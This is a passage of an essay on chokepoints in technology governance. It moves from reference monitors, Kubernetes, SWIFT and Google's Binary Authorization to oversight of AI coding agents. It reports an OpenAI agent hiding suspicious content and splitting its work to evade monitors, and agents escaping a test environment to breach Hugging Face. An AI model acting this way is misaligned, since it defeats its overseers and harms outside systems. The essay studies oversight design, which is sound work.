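# Chokepoints as governance levers: placing checks on required technical paths

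## What a chokepoint is

In technology governance, a chokepoint is a technical path that someone must use to take a particular action. An overseer can place a check on the path, and the check then runs every time someone takes that action. Governments have used chokepoints in international banking, and engineers use them inside software companies. More recent proposals would apply the idea to AI, mainly through the computing power that large models need.

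Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies use to run programs across large groups of machines, contains a small and fairly complete example of a chokepoint. An engineer who wants to start a program sends a request to a central component called the API server. The server checks who sent the request and whether that person has permission. Before storing the request, it also runs a series of admission controllers, pieces of code that inspect the request and sometimes modify it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, if any one of them rejects the request, the server refuses the whole request and returns an error. An administrator might use this to block "privileged" containers, which are packaged programs with far-reaching access to the underlying machine, even when the engineer has permission to start programs. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a similar check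 on the company's own production software. Guo, in *Deploy only what you trust*, introduced a commercial version as a "policy enforcement chokepoint", so engineers already use the word.

A path is the series of technical steps someone uses to carry out an activity. It is a chokepoint for a given actor at a given time if that actor must use it to carry out the activity. A check is a step on a path that records, inspects or refuses what passes. A chokepoint can exist without a check. SWIFT, the bank messaging network, was a nearly compulsory path for years before any government had a check on it. Many careful checks, meanwhile, are on paths that people can avoid.

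Coverage is the share of relevant events on which a check runs. Kubernetes has an optional check on images, the files from which containers start, but it does not run on images that a program attaches as storage, so its coverage of images is incomplete. An override is a permitted way past a check, such as an emergency procedure. A substitute route is another way to carry out the activity without meeting the check. A gatekeeper is a party, other than the one under oversight, that can refuse passage. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed a theory of gatekeepers.

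### For whom, for what, and when

People often call something a chokepoint without qualification, and this causes a lot of confusion. Kubernetes shows how much the qualifications matter.

Identifying a chokepoint starts with the activity it is meant to control. Admission controllers, for example, run on requests to create, change or delete something, but not on requests to read. Someone who only wants to read stored data therefore faces only the earlier permissions check.

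The actor matters just as much. In a May 2026 announcement, Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged that a sufficiently privileged user can delete the admission policies. The server deliberately doesn't apply these policies to requests to change them, because a faulty policy could then block its own repair and lock everyone out. The announcement also describes a gap at start-up, when the server is already answering requests but the policies aren't yet active because they don't exist until someone creates them. After a restore from backup, this gap can be long.

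The developers' remedy, still experimental, is to let administrators keep policies as files on the server's disk. The server loads them before it answers any request and won't start if any file is invalid, which closes the gap at start-up. Such a policy can also forbid the deletion of other policies. An administrator working through the API can't remove a policy stored this way, but someone who can edit the files on disk can, and somebody must have that access to repair bad policies. The files also create a new risk of uneven coverage. Where several API servers run side by side, each loads its own copy, and Kubernetes does nothing to keep the copies the same.

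### Where the idea comes from

Computer security researchers worked out most of this in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the Air Force had mostly relied on keeping outsiders away and clearing every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine. This approach no longer worked once people with different clearances shared a computer, because a hostile person might now be a legitimate user who could write and run programs. An expert panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommended building systems around a "reference monitor". This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each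 thing they might use, and the permitted kinds of use in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can make it approve anything. It must always be invoked. And it must be small enough that someone can be sure the analysis and tests of it are complete, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works correctly in every case.

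The report then applies the requirements to a real machine, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware worked partly like a reference monitor, confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. It was not safe from tampering either, since several teams had already broken in. No team was known at the time to have failed in such an exercise, but Anderson would have put little faith in a failure as proof of safety, because it would show only that one particular team could not get in.

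Anderson's comment on exemptions seems to me the most useful part for governance.

If the check doesn't run for some programs, he wrote, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to verification. Similarly, if an institution lets trusted customers skip an identity check, its security depends on whatever keeps those customers honest.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the second requirement into a general design principle called "complete mediation", which says that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The check has to run during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, where Kubernetes had its gap, as well as in normal operation. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Designers should distrust schemes that save time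 by remembering an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. The sample settings for the Kubernetes image check do remember approvals, for fifty seconds. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and remembering approvals that briefly to save time is probably reasonable in most cases.

The same sample settings admit an image when the service that decides on images fails to respond. This fits less well with another of their principles, "fail-safe defaults", which is to refuse access unless it has been permitted. They reason that a mistake in a system of permissions tends to shut out someone who should have got in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a system of prohibitions tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice.

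According to Anderson, the reference monitor concept also assumes, but doesn't supply, reliable identification of users, physical security and protected communications. An organization can manage these on its own computers, but for a supplier with customers around the world, finding out who the customer really is may be the harder problem.

### Four things that resemble a chokepoint

A default is what happens unless someone chooses otherwise. Kubernetes 1.36 comes with nineteen admission controllers switched on. These are defaults for an administrator, who can switch any of them off with a start-up option, but they are checks on a chokepoint for ordinary users, who cannot.

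A legal duty attaches consequences to an act but doesn't prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder mention the "Top Secret" label on a military document. Anyone who passes the document on risks severe penalties, but the label doesn't stop them from doing so. But laws can require someone to install a check, as many proposals for AI would.

A scheduled audit runs at set intervals. Google, for example, compares the jobs running on its machines with current policy at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that don't conform. This is useful because policies change after a job has started, but a job can break the rules for hours before anyone finds out.

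The bottleneck that people most often mistake for a chokepoint is the market bottleneck, where one or a few suppliers dominate a market. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks, had reached that position by the 1990s. Farrell and Newman (2019) recount in *Weaponised interdependence* that the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopolistic position, and that SWIFT consequently had to open its network to more institutions. Competition policy usually aims to widen access in this way, whereas someone who wants to use the network for oversight wants the power to block some users, or at least to watch them.

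Dominance also doesn't prove that a path is required. Farrell and Newman distinguish the power of controlling a network's hub from the power of having a large market. They argue that if the United States and the European Union had only been able to close their own markets, their adversaries could easily have found other financial partners. It was much harder to find an alternative to SWIFT, which by 2016 served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

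### Seeing and refusing

A recording check logs what passes so that someone can examine it later, while a blocking check stops whatever fails it. SWIFT has had both, about ten years apart.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena the data. SWIFT kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia, which made resistance difficult, and it secretly supplied payment information for years. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that flows through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone.

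The "chokepoint effect" is the capacity to limit or penalize other people's use of a hub. In 2012 the EU banned financial messaging services for the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them. About nineteen Iranian banks had been using the network in 2010. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations over its nuclear programme.

Farrell and Newman use "chokepoint" only for the refusal of access. In the broader sense of a path that users must take, SWIFT was always a chokepoint, and only the check placed on it changed.

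Denying access took more political support than monitoring did. The Treasury got its data with subpoenas, though it later had to defend the programme against European objections. Cutting off Iran took pressure from both Washington and Brussels. Farrell and Newman find a similar difference on the internet, where the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for making them cut off other countries. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Farrell and Newman say some states might be able to deny access but not monitor.

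Saltzer and Schroeder compare recording to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get at the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will know. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on recording, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. A recording check therefore needs a log that the people being observed can't alter, and somebody has to read it.

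### The vocabulary of AI computing

Training produces an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines or fine-tune it, which means training it further on extra data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

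Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. As *AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains, FLOP measures the amount of work and FLOP per second measures the rate, so a machine that performs one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of that size would take one such machine more than 3,000 years, while about 11,600 of them running continuously could finish it in 100 days.

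The chips that do this work are mainly GPUs, which began as graphics processors, and TPUs, which Google designed for machine learning. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that GPU performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that pace, the price of a fixed amount of computing halves in under three years, so more companies will be able to afford a training run that only a few can afford today. This is one more reason to attach a date to any claim about a chokepoint.

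A data centre is a building full of such machines, with the electricity, cooling and network links to run them. A cloud provider owns or leases data centres and rents out computing power to customers. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules that one program follows to send requests to another. A developer that offers its model through an API keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send in text and get text back.

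Proposals for AI chokepoints focus on three channels: access to compute, deployment, and outbound communication. A developer that rents its machines has to go through a cloud provider, which could ask who the customer is and what the machines are for. A developer with its own data centre avoids that check, although it had to buy the chips from someone. Deployment is the step that puts a model into use. Every request through an API crosses the developer's servers, but someone running an open-weight model on a private machine doesn't need anyone else's servers. A check that applies only at release can also miss internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it hasn't released. Outbound communication is the data that leaves a data centre. A thief stealing a model's weights over the network has to send a very large file through the outgoing link, but could avoid the link by carrying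 the weights out on a storage drive.

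## Why a check on a required path runs without being ordered

The argument for putting a check on a chokepoint goes roughly like this:

1. The actor must use the path to carry out the activity.
2. Using the path triggers the check.
3. So the check runs whenever the activity happens.
4. Someone acts on what the check finds.
5. So the activity is under oversight.

The first three lines of the argument hold. If every release of a program has to go through one server, and the server inspects whatever it receives, then every release is inspected without anyone having to request it. Showing that these inspections provide oversight is harder. A check can run on every release and still miss the bad ones, so the argument needs an extra premise, that the check can distinguish good releases from bad ones. And unless the check blocks what it flags, line 4 depends on people, who may be too busy to act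 on the flags.

In practice most of these premises are partly true, so it helps to turn them into quantities.

### Coverage, detection and response

For any given kind of bad event:

**share of bad events stopped = coverage of bad events × detection rate × response rate**

Coverage here counts only bad events. The detection rate is the share of covered bad events that the check flags, and the response rate is the share of flagged bad events that someone, or the check itself, then stops. Each rate applies only to the bad events counted in the previous stage, so multiplying the three rates gives an exact result even if they influence each other. The formula leaves out bad events that people stop in some other way, such as when a colleague happens to notice.

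Suppose a company produces 100 faulty releases, its check flags 80% of the faulty releases it examines, and staff stop every release it flags. If the check is optional and teams run it on only 20 of the 100, staff stop 16. If every release has to go through the check, they stop 80. Improving the optional check wouldn't close this gap, because even a perfect one would flag only the 20 it examines.

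The gain could disappear, though, if staff act on too few alerts. A required check produces more alerts, including false alarms, and staff may start to ignore them. If they act on only 15% of the correct alerts, the required check stops 12 faulty releases, fewer than the optional one did. With these numbers, the required check stops more faulty releases than the optional one only if staff act on more than 20% of the correct alerts.

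Coverage of bad events can be far lower than coverage of all events, so the 20% in the example is not as pessimistic as it may look. Suppose the 100 faulty releases are among 1,000, and teams run the optional check on 65% of the sound releases and 20% of the faulty ones. The check then runs on 605 releases, and a manager looking at the total would see coverage of about 60%.

People who know a release would fail have the most to lose by running an optional check, so they are the most likely to skip it. The same pattern can arise without dishonesty, because a team that is behind schedule is more likely both to skip an optional step and to make mistakes.

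Making a check compulsory can also lower its detection rate, because people and AI systems that can no longer avoid it may try to fool it. IT Brief UK describes a case from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, in which an agent tried to obscure suspicious content and split its work into small steps so that no single step looked like a problem. It later switched to an approach that complied with its constraints. If the check in the example caught only half of the 80 faulty releases that teams used to keep away from it, it would stop 56 in all. That is still far more than the 16 it stopped when it was voluntary, but fewer than the 80 predicted from its detection rate among volunteers.

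### What compulsion does to coverage

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. GitHub, a website where many developers store and share code, long made this optional for most users. By May 2022, only about 16.5% of its active users had it, as did only 6.44% of users of npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* (2022). In March 2023, GitHub began requiring it of people who contribute code. Nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024).

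Comparing 16.5% with 95% overstates the effect, because the first figure is a share of all active users and the second is a share of contributors whom GitHub selected for their privileges or specific past actions. Those contributors may already have been keener on security. Among all active contributors, including people who were exempt because they only comment on issues, adoption rose by 54%. The requirement seems to have produced nearly complete adoption where it applied and a much smaller change overall.

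The check may still work on the remaining 5%. According to GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication*, users in each selected group have 45 days to enrol and must do so to keep their access, so those who don't presumably lose it.

GitHub also mentions that attackers had taken over npm packages through accounts without two-factor login. This is weak evidence that bad events cluster where an optional check doesn't run. If about 94% of npm users didn't use two-factor login, attackers choosing victims at random would mostly have hit such accounts too.

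GitHub, by contrast, changed a default to reduce leaks of "secrets", the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other services. Developers sometimes publish these by accident along with their code. From August 2023, users could choose to have GitHub scan their uploads and block any that contained a recognised secret. GitHub began switching this on for everyone's uploads to public repositories in February 2024, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). Users who think a secret is safe can still bypass the block.

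This deals well with forgetfulness, which is probably the main cause of leaked passwords. It does much less to stop someone who wants the upload to go through. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, a bypass doesn't generate an alert unless the repository has separate protection. New public repositories owned by personal accounts have had that protection by default since March 2024, but the default excludes existing repositories and those owned by organisations, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* (2024). An administrator can also turn the protection off. So a default can cover nearly all accidents while still letting people bypass it deliberately.

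### The same analysis in two places

The best-known example of a check that worked after someone moved it is Facebook's Infer, a program that looks for errors in other programs by examining their code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran Infer once a night over the entire code of its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none of them. Most of the issues were probably real, since the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

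The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues read a developer's change before it joins the main code. Infer examined each change and posted its findings as review comments. After the move, developers fixed more than 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

Almost all of the gain was in response, since coverage was already high and detection was about the same. The nightly run was also automatic, and it covered the whole app, which is more than Infer looks at when it examines a single change. The comparison therefore doesn't show that automatic checks work better than optional ones.

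Facebook's engineers gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching between problems. A developer who gets a report about other code has to put the current problem aside and reconstruct the old one, whereas a developer in code review is already thinking about the code in question. This works only if the comments arrive quickly. The Infer team aimed for 15 to 20 minutes on average, and Distefano and colleagues thought an hour or more could be too late.

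The other explanation was relevance. It can be hard to work out who should fix an error in a large body of code, and the person who introduced it may have left the company. In code review, the person who sees the comment has usually just written the faulty line.

The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly sample was small, though a jump from almost zero to over 70% is too big to put down to chance. A more serious problem is that the issues were different. In code review, Infer normally reports only problems that the new change introduces, while the nightly list could include old errors in an app that already worked, which developers may reasonably care less about. That difference could explain some of the improvement. But new issues are much easier to separate from old ones at the point where the change comes in, so the difference is partly an advantage of checking there.

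Facebook still uses the whole-codebase runs for occasional clean-ups. Since 2014, its developers have fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer flagged, mostly through the code-review version.

Facebook's *Fix Fast*, a later company account, supports the engineers' explanations. A defect that takes minutes to fix while the engineer is still writing the code takes hours during review and days once the code is in use. When a task passed through three or more owners, close to half of the total time was spent finding the right one. *Fix Fast* also reports that, with many checks in place, one change could generate hundreds of signals, an engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and important warnings got lost among trivial ones. The designer of any single check is likely to miss this drawback of compulsory coverage, since each new check takes attention away from the others.

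Detection is the hardest of the three rates to measure, because a company can count how often a check ran and how often someone acted on it, but not the errors nobody has found. Distefano and colleagues acknowledge this and track only the missed bugs that later turn up some other way. They report that Zoncolan, Facebook's tool for finding security flaws, detected 43.3% of severe security bugs. That figure can only include known bugs, so the true detection rate may well be lower.

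### Approving without reading

One way to address the detection problem is to plant bad events and count how many the check catches. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, did this with people who approve AI coding agents' actions.

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and many of them ask permission before doing anything risky. In principle, this check has excellent coverage, because the agent can't proceed until a person agrees. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them.

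Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

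One reason for caution about these numbers is that Anthropic was arguing for using the classifier by default. Another is that the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and people are presumably somewhat more careful with their own files. But they would have to be much more careful to close the gap, and the decline within sessions is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

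The study can't show whether testers read the command and missed the danger or never read it, so the 13.6% reflects both whether they noticed the danger and how they responded. Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over all sessions and real users performed like the testers, asking for permission would stop about 10% of them (75% × 13.6%).

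Developers' own accounts are more flattering but support the same conclusion. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

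The content of the requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

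The evidence on code review is more ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

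Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents were improving, reviewers were right to approve more of their work. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, which the paper treats as some evidence for habituation. This evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who is happy with a change has less to comment on. Planting faulty submissions, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, would be a much better test.

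People can still review some things. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This may simply be because a plan contains more to object to, but it's plausible that people give proper attention to a few large decisions and very little to hundreds of small ones. A designer who needs human judgement at a chokepoint should probably let an automatic check handle the routine cases and leave the rest to a person.

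### Alerts that lead nowhere

When a check only records or warns, the response can fail even if everyone agrees the alert is correct. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams' fear that replacing a credential will break the systems that rely on it. Removing a password from an upload before publication is easy by comparison, which is a strong argument for checking at upload even if a later scan would find the same secrets.

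An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved failures of both coverage and response. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's AI agents got out of the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and a large majority of the company's internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the tests where the incident began.

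In March, IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding-agent traffic escaped monitoring. This is consistent with what happened in July because the figure covered a different activity. OpenAI had deliberately run the cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards to find out what the models could do. Some of its riskiest activity therefore had some of its weakest coverage, although nobody was trying to hide anything. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made with hindsight, but it suggests that coverage was a large part of the problem.

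Better coverage might still not have been enough. Another monitoring tool had raised an alert about suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A different team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

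The company has now extended monitoring of its models' reasoning to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It now also expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to the response, so a responder who is still undecided stops the activity. The rule seems clearly better than leaving the decision open, but a tired responder can dismiss an alert as false, much as a tired developer approves a command.

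### The decision that remains

Someone has to order the check at the start, deciding whether to install it, what it should look for and whom it should cover. A chokepoint therefore can't supply the will to oversee something where there is none, but it reduces how often that will is needed. An optional check runs only if someone decides in favour of it each time. Once a check is in place on a required path, it runs by default, and anyone who wants it gone has to take some action, which others may notice.

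In practice, putting a check on a required path tends to take several decisions. GitHub announced its two-factor requirement in May 2022, began enforcing it ten months later and extended it to one group of users after another. For each group, GitHub had to decide again who was important enough to include.

The decision also has to be made again whenever someone asks for an exemption. Small standing permissions may add up to more exemptions than emergency overrides do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow practically anything. Its automatic mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so the company has in effect taken back exemptions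 that users had given themselves. Users can still switch to another mode, and an organisation's administrators can disable the automatic one.

Facebook planned to let its systems temporarily disable a detector that produces too many useless warnings until an engineer can look into it. This is sensible, because noisy detectors make people respond less to all the others. But the check stays off until someone finds time to fix it, so during a repair a person once again has to order the check.

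New activities are the easiest to overlook, because when existing checks don't cover them, a company has to decide again whether to extend the checks and may not realise there is a decision to make. OpenAI had never extended its reasoning monitors to cover the July tests, so the tests ran without them and nobody had to switch them off.

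## Checks that block software deployment, and their overrides

For more than a decade, Google has run a check called Binary Authorization for Borg that can block programs from being deployed on its production machines. Borg is the system that decides which machines run which programs, much as Kubernetes does elsewhere. Google designed the check to reduce insider risk, which includes both employees who misuse their access to user data and outsiders who steal an employee's credentials. It is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from running code that reads users' data.

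### From a code change to a running job

The process starts with code review. Most of Google's source code is in one central repository, and at least one engineer besides the author has to approve each change. Individual changes to open-source code from outside Google often don't get the same scrutiny.

A central build system then turns the source code into a binary, the file that machines run. For each binary it produces provenance, a signed record of how it made the file. The record lists the source code and other software that went in, the build settings, and a cryptographic hash of the binary, which is a short string computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so nobody can swap in a different binary and keep the old record, and the signature protects the record itself from tampering.

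Next, an engineer asks Borg to start a job, which will run under the identity of a particular service. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, consults the check, which looks up the policy for that service. The default policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the binary back to source code that people can read.
- The code came from the approved place in the repository, which generally means that someone reviewed it.
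- The job's settings went through the same review as code, since a bad setting can do as much damage as a bad program.

*Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, describes how the system decides whether to run a job. The system verifies the signature on the provenance record, compares the hash in the record with the binary's hash, and then tests the record against the policy's rules. If the job passes, Borg Prime gives it a certificate and starts it. Otherwise, Borg Prime refuses to start it, even when the engineer has permission to start jobs for that service. Loosening the policy also takes two people, because a policy change is a code change and needs review.

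### Why the certificate matters

A job uses its certificate to prove its identity to other services. A service that holds user data responds only to identities with permission to see that data.

The check is hard to skip because most production programs are useless if they can't talk to other services, and the only proper way to get the certificate they need for that is to pass the check. If an engineer started a program on one of Google's machines without going through Borg Prime, the program might run, but it would have no certificate to prove to other services that it was entitled to their data. The engineer would have to obtain a certificate from Borg Prime by fraud or steal one from a job that had passed the check.

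Before the certificate, giving permissions to a service's identity meant trusting everyone who could run jobs under that identity. When Google first described the check publicly in 2019, it described the change as a shift to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code that nobody can modify without approval.

Withholding a certificate protects data better than it protects machines. A program that needs nothing from other services, such as a cryptocurrency miner, would lose little without one. Stopping that program requires control over what the machines will run. Spradlin and colleagues recommend setting Kubernetes worker machines to accept requests only from the central controller. They concede that the machines' operating systems and Kubernetes itself must be installed by another path, which needs its own check.

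### One repository, one scheduler, then a mandate

The check was relatively easy to add because Google's engineers already used the same few systems. According to Google, most teams shared a single source repository, review process, build system and deployment system, and code review was already part of the culture. The check would have had no common record to rely on if each team had built software its own way. If teams had started programs through a dozen schedulers, each scheduler would have needed its own check, and the one with the weakest check would have become the way around the others. At first the check covered only Borg jobs from Google's standard build process, but Google later extended it to other environments.

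Google first asked a handful of service owners to adopt the check voluntarily, before making anything mandatory. It chose owners who would benefit immediately and were willing to give feedback. It then set up a team to manage the change and found an accountable owner in each product group. Google says that finding those accountable owners affected the rollout's success more than anything else. It also helped that the check could automate some of the work of showing that financial systems met the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate reporting. By June 2021 the check had been in use for over eight years and was mandatory for all production workloads, according to Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021).

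The check also went from recording violations to blocking them. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, say that Google started in "dry-run" mode, which logged violations but let jobs start. This was safe, but the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually get enforcement almost from the start. Lees and Chuvakin also recommend writing a policy for a whole part of the organisation, so that it covers new projects as soon as they are created. That would help with the kind of gap OpenAI had in July, when nobody had extended its monitors to a new set of tests. Their article also promotes a Google product, but this advice is sound whichever product one uses.

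Google originally kept provenance in a database and looked up each file by its hash. Many builds produce an empty file, and all empty files have the same hash, so the database held millions of records for that one hash. Engineers could get a refusal saying that none of 497,129 records met the policy, which didn't help them work out what to fix. Some lookups took thousands of times longer than the target of a tenth of a second. Spradlin and colleagues now advise attaching the provenance to the file and telling the engineer exactly what failed. Slow and confusing refusals also encourage people to use the override.

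### The emergency flag

Google needs an override because its check can block urgent repairs. If a service is down, waiting for a review may do more harm than running unreviewed code, and the check itself can break. An engineer can therefore set an emergency flag on a request to start the job anyway, but must write a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the team that owns the service. It also notifies Google's central security team, since the owning team may be the one bypassing the check.

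The flag applies to one job, which the check then records instead of blocking. Google's daily audit of running jobs also covers jobs started under the flag, so an emergency job can't quietly become permanent unless its owners ignore the notices.

In rare cases, a service with an adequate justification can also get a standing exception that opts it out of blocking altogether. Every Borg service must have a policy, but the policy for a service with no access to sensitive data can be much weaker or even turn the check off. A service that handles sensitive data can get the same treatment through an approved exception, which Google also calls rare. So "mandatory for all production workloads" seems to mean that every service must have a policy, though some services may have no effective check.

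### When the override becomes the normal route

Tracking the share of deployments that use the emergency flag can be misleading, because that share can be small even when most of the deployments that violate the policy go ahead. Suppose engineers request 10,000 deployments in a month, and 100 of them don't meet the policy. The check blocks 40 of these, and engineers push the other 60 through with the flag. Overrides are only 0.6% of requested deployments, but they let through 60% of the deployments that the check was supposed to stop.

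The second figure is more informative, and a company could calculate it by testing emergency jobs against the policy after they start. However, engineers who expect a refusal will often fix their code before asking, and the figure doesn't count those fixes. It also leaves out standing exceptions. If another 1,500 deployments came from services with the check turned off, neither percentage would change, so a company also needs to know what share of its jobs with access to sensitive data ran under a full policy. Google's descriptions of its system include none of these numbers.

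The absolute number of overrides also matters, because someone has to read the justifications. Spradlin and colleagues want every emergency deployment to raise an alarm and be audited quickly, and they warn that if there are too many, auditors may be unable to tell malicious use from legitimate use. Google starts more than four billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin. If one in 100,000 started under an override, that would be more than 40,000 a week. One job can start many containers, so there would be fewer requests to audit, but at this scale even a tiny override rate can still produce more requests than a team can read.

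The reasons people use an override are probably the best sign of trouble. Emergencies are hard to predict, so if the same service needs the override every Friday, the normal deployment route lacks something the service needs. The remedy is usually to fix that route, since forbidding the override would leave the need in place.

### The exception for machine learning

Google says a few kinds of work are poorly suited to human review before deployment, and names iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis. It uses "alternative controls" for these instead, but doesn't say what they are.

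A researcher training a model may change a few lines of code, run the program, look at the result and change it again, many times a day. Most of those versions are soon discarded. Requiring a colleague to approve each one would slow the work enormously, and the colleague would probably start approving them without reading. A reviewer may also learn less than they would from reviewing ordinary software, because a trained model's behaviour depends heavily on its data and weights, which can't be judged by reading the code.

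This exception is small for Google as a whole, but at an AI developer it could cover much of the most important work. People running experiments often need access to model weights and large amounts of computing power, the things an insider would most want to steal or misuse. An AI developer that copied Google's system, including the exception, might have weak checks on its research even if its checks on other software, such as billing, were excellent.

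However, the exception covers only advance review by a person. A build system can still record what code went into an experiment, and Borg Prime could refuse a certificate to any job without such a record. One of Google's weaker policies works roughly like this, requiring only that the company can trace the code. A developer could combine traceable code with tight limits on what each experiment can reach, and require a second person only when an experiment needs something outside those limits. Some bad experiments would run, but this approach would limit the damage and leave a record of who ran what.

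### Taking the check outside Google

In 2021 Google turned the ideas behind its check into a public framework called SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, and donated it to the Open Source Security Foundation. Version 1.0 followed in April 2023, as Google (2023) announced. The current specification grades how a producer builds its software:

| Build level | Main requirement | What it guards against |
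|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes; it is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from the signing keys | Tampering during the build |

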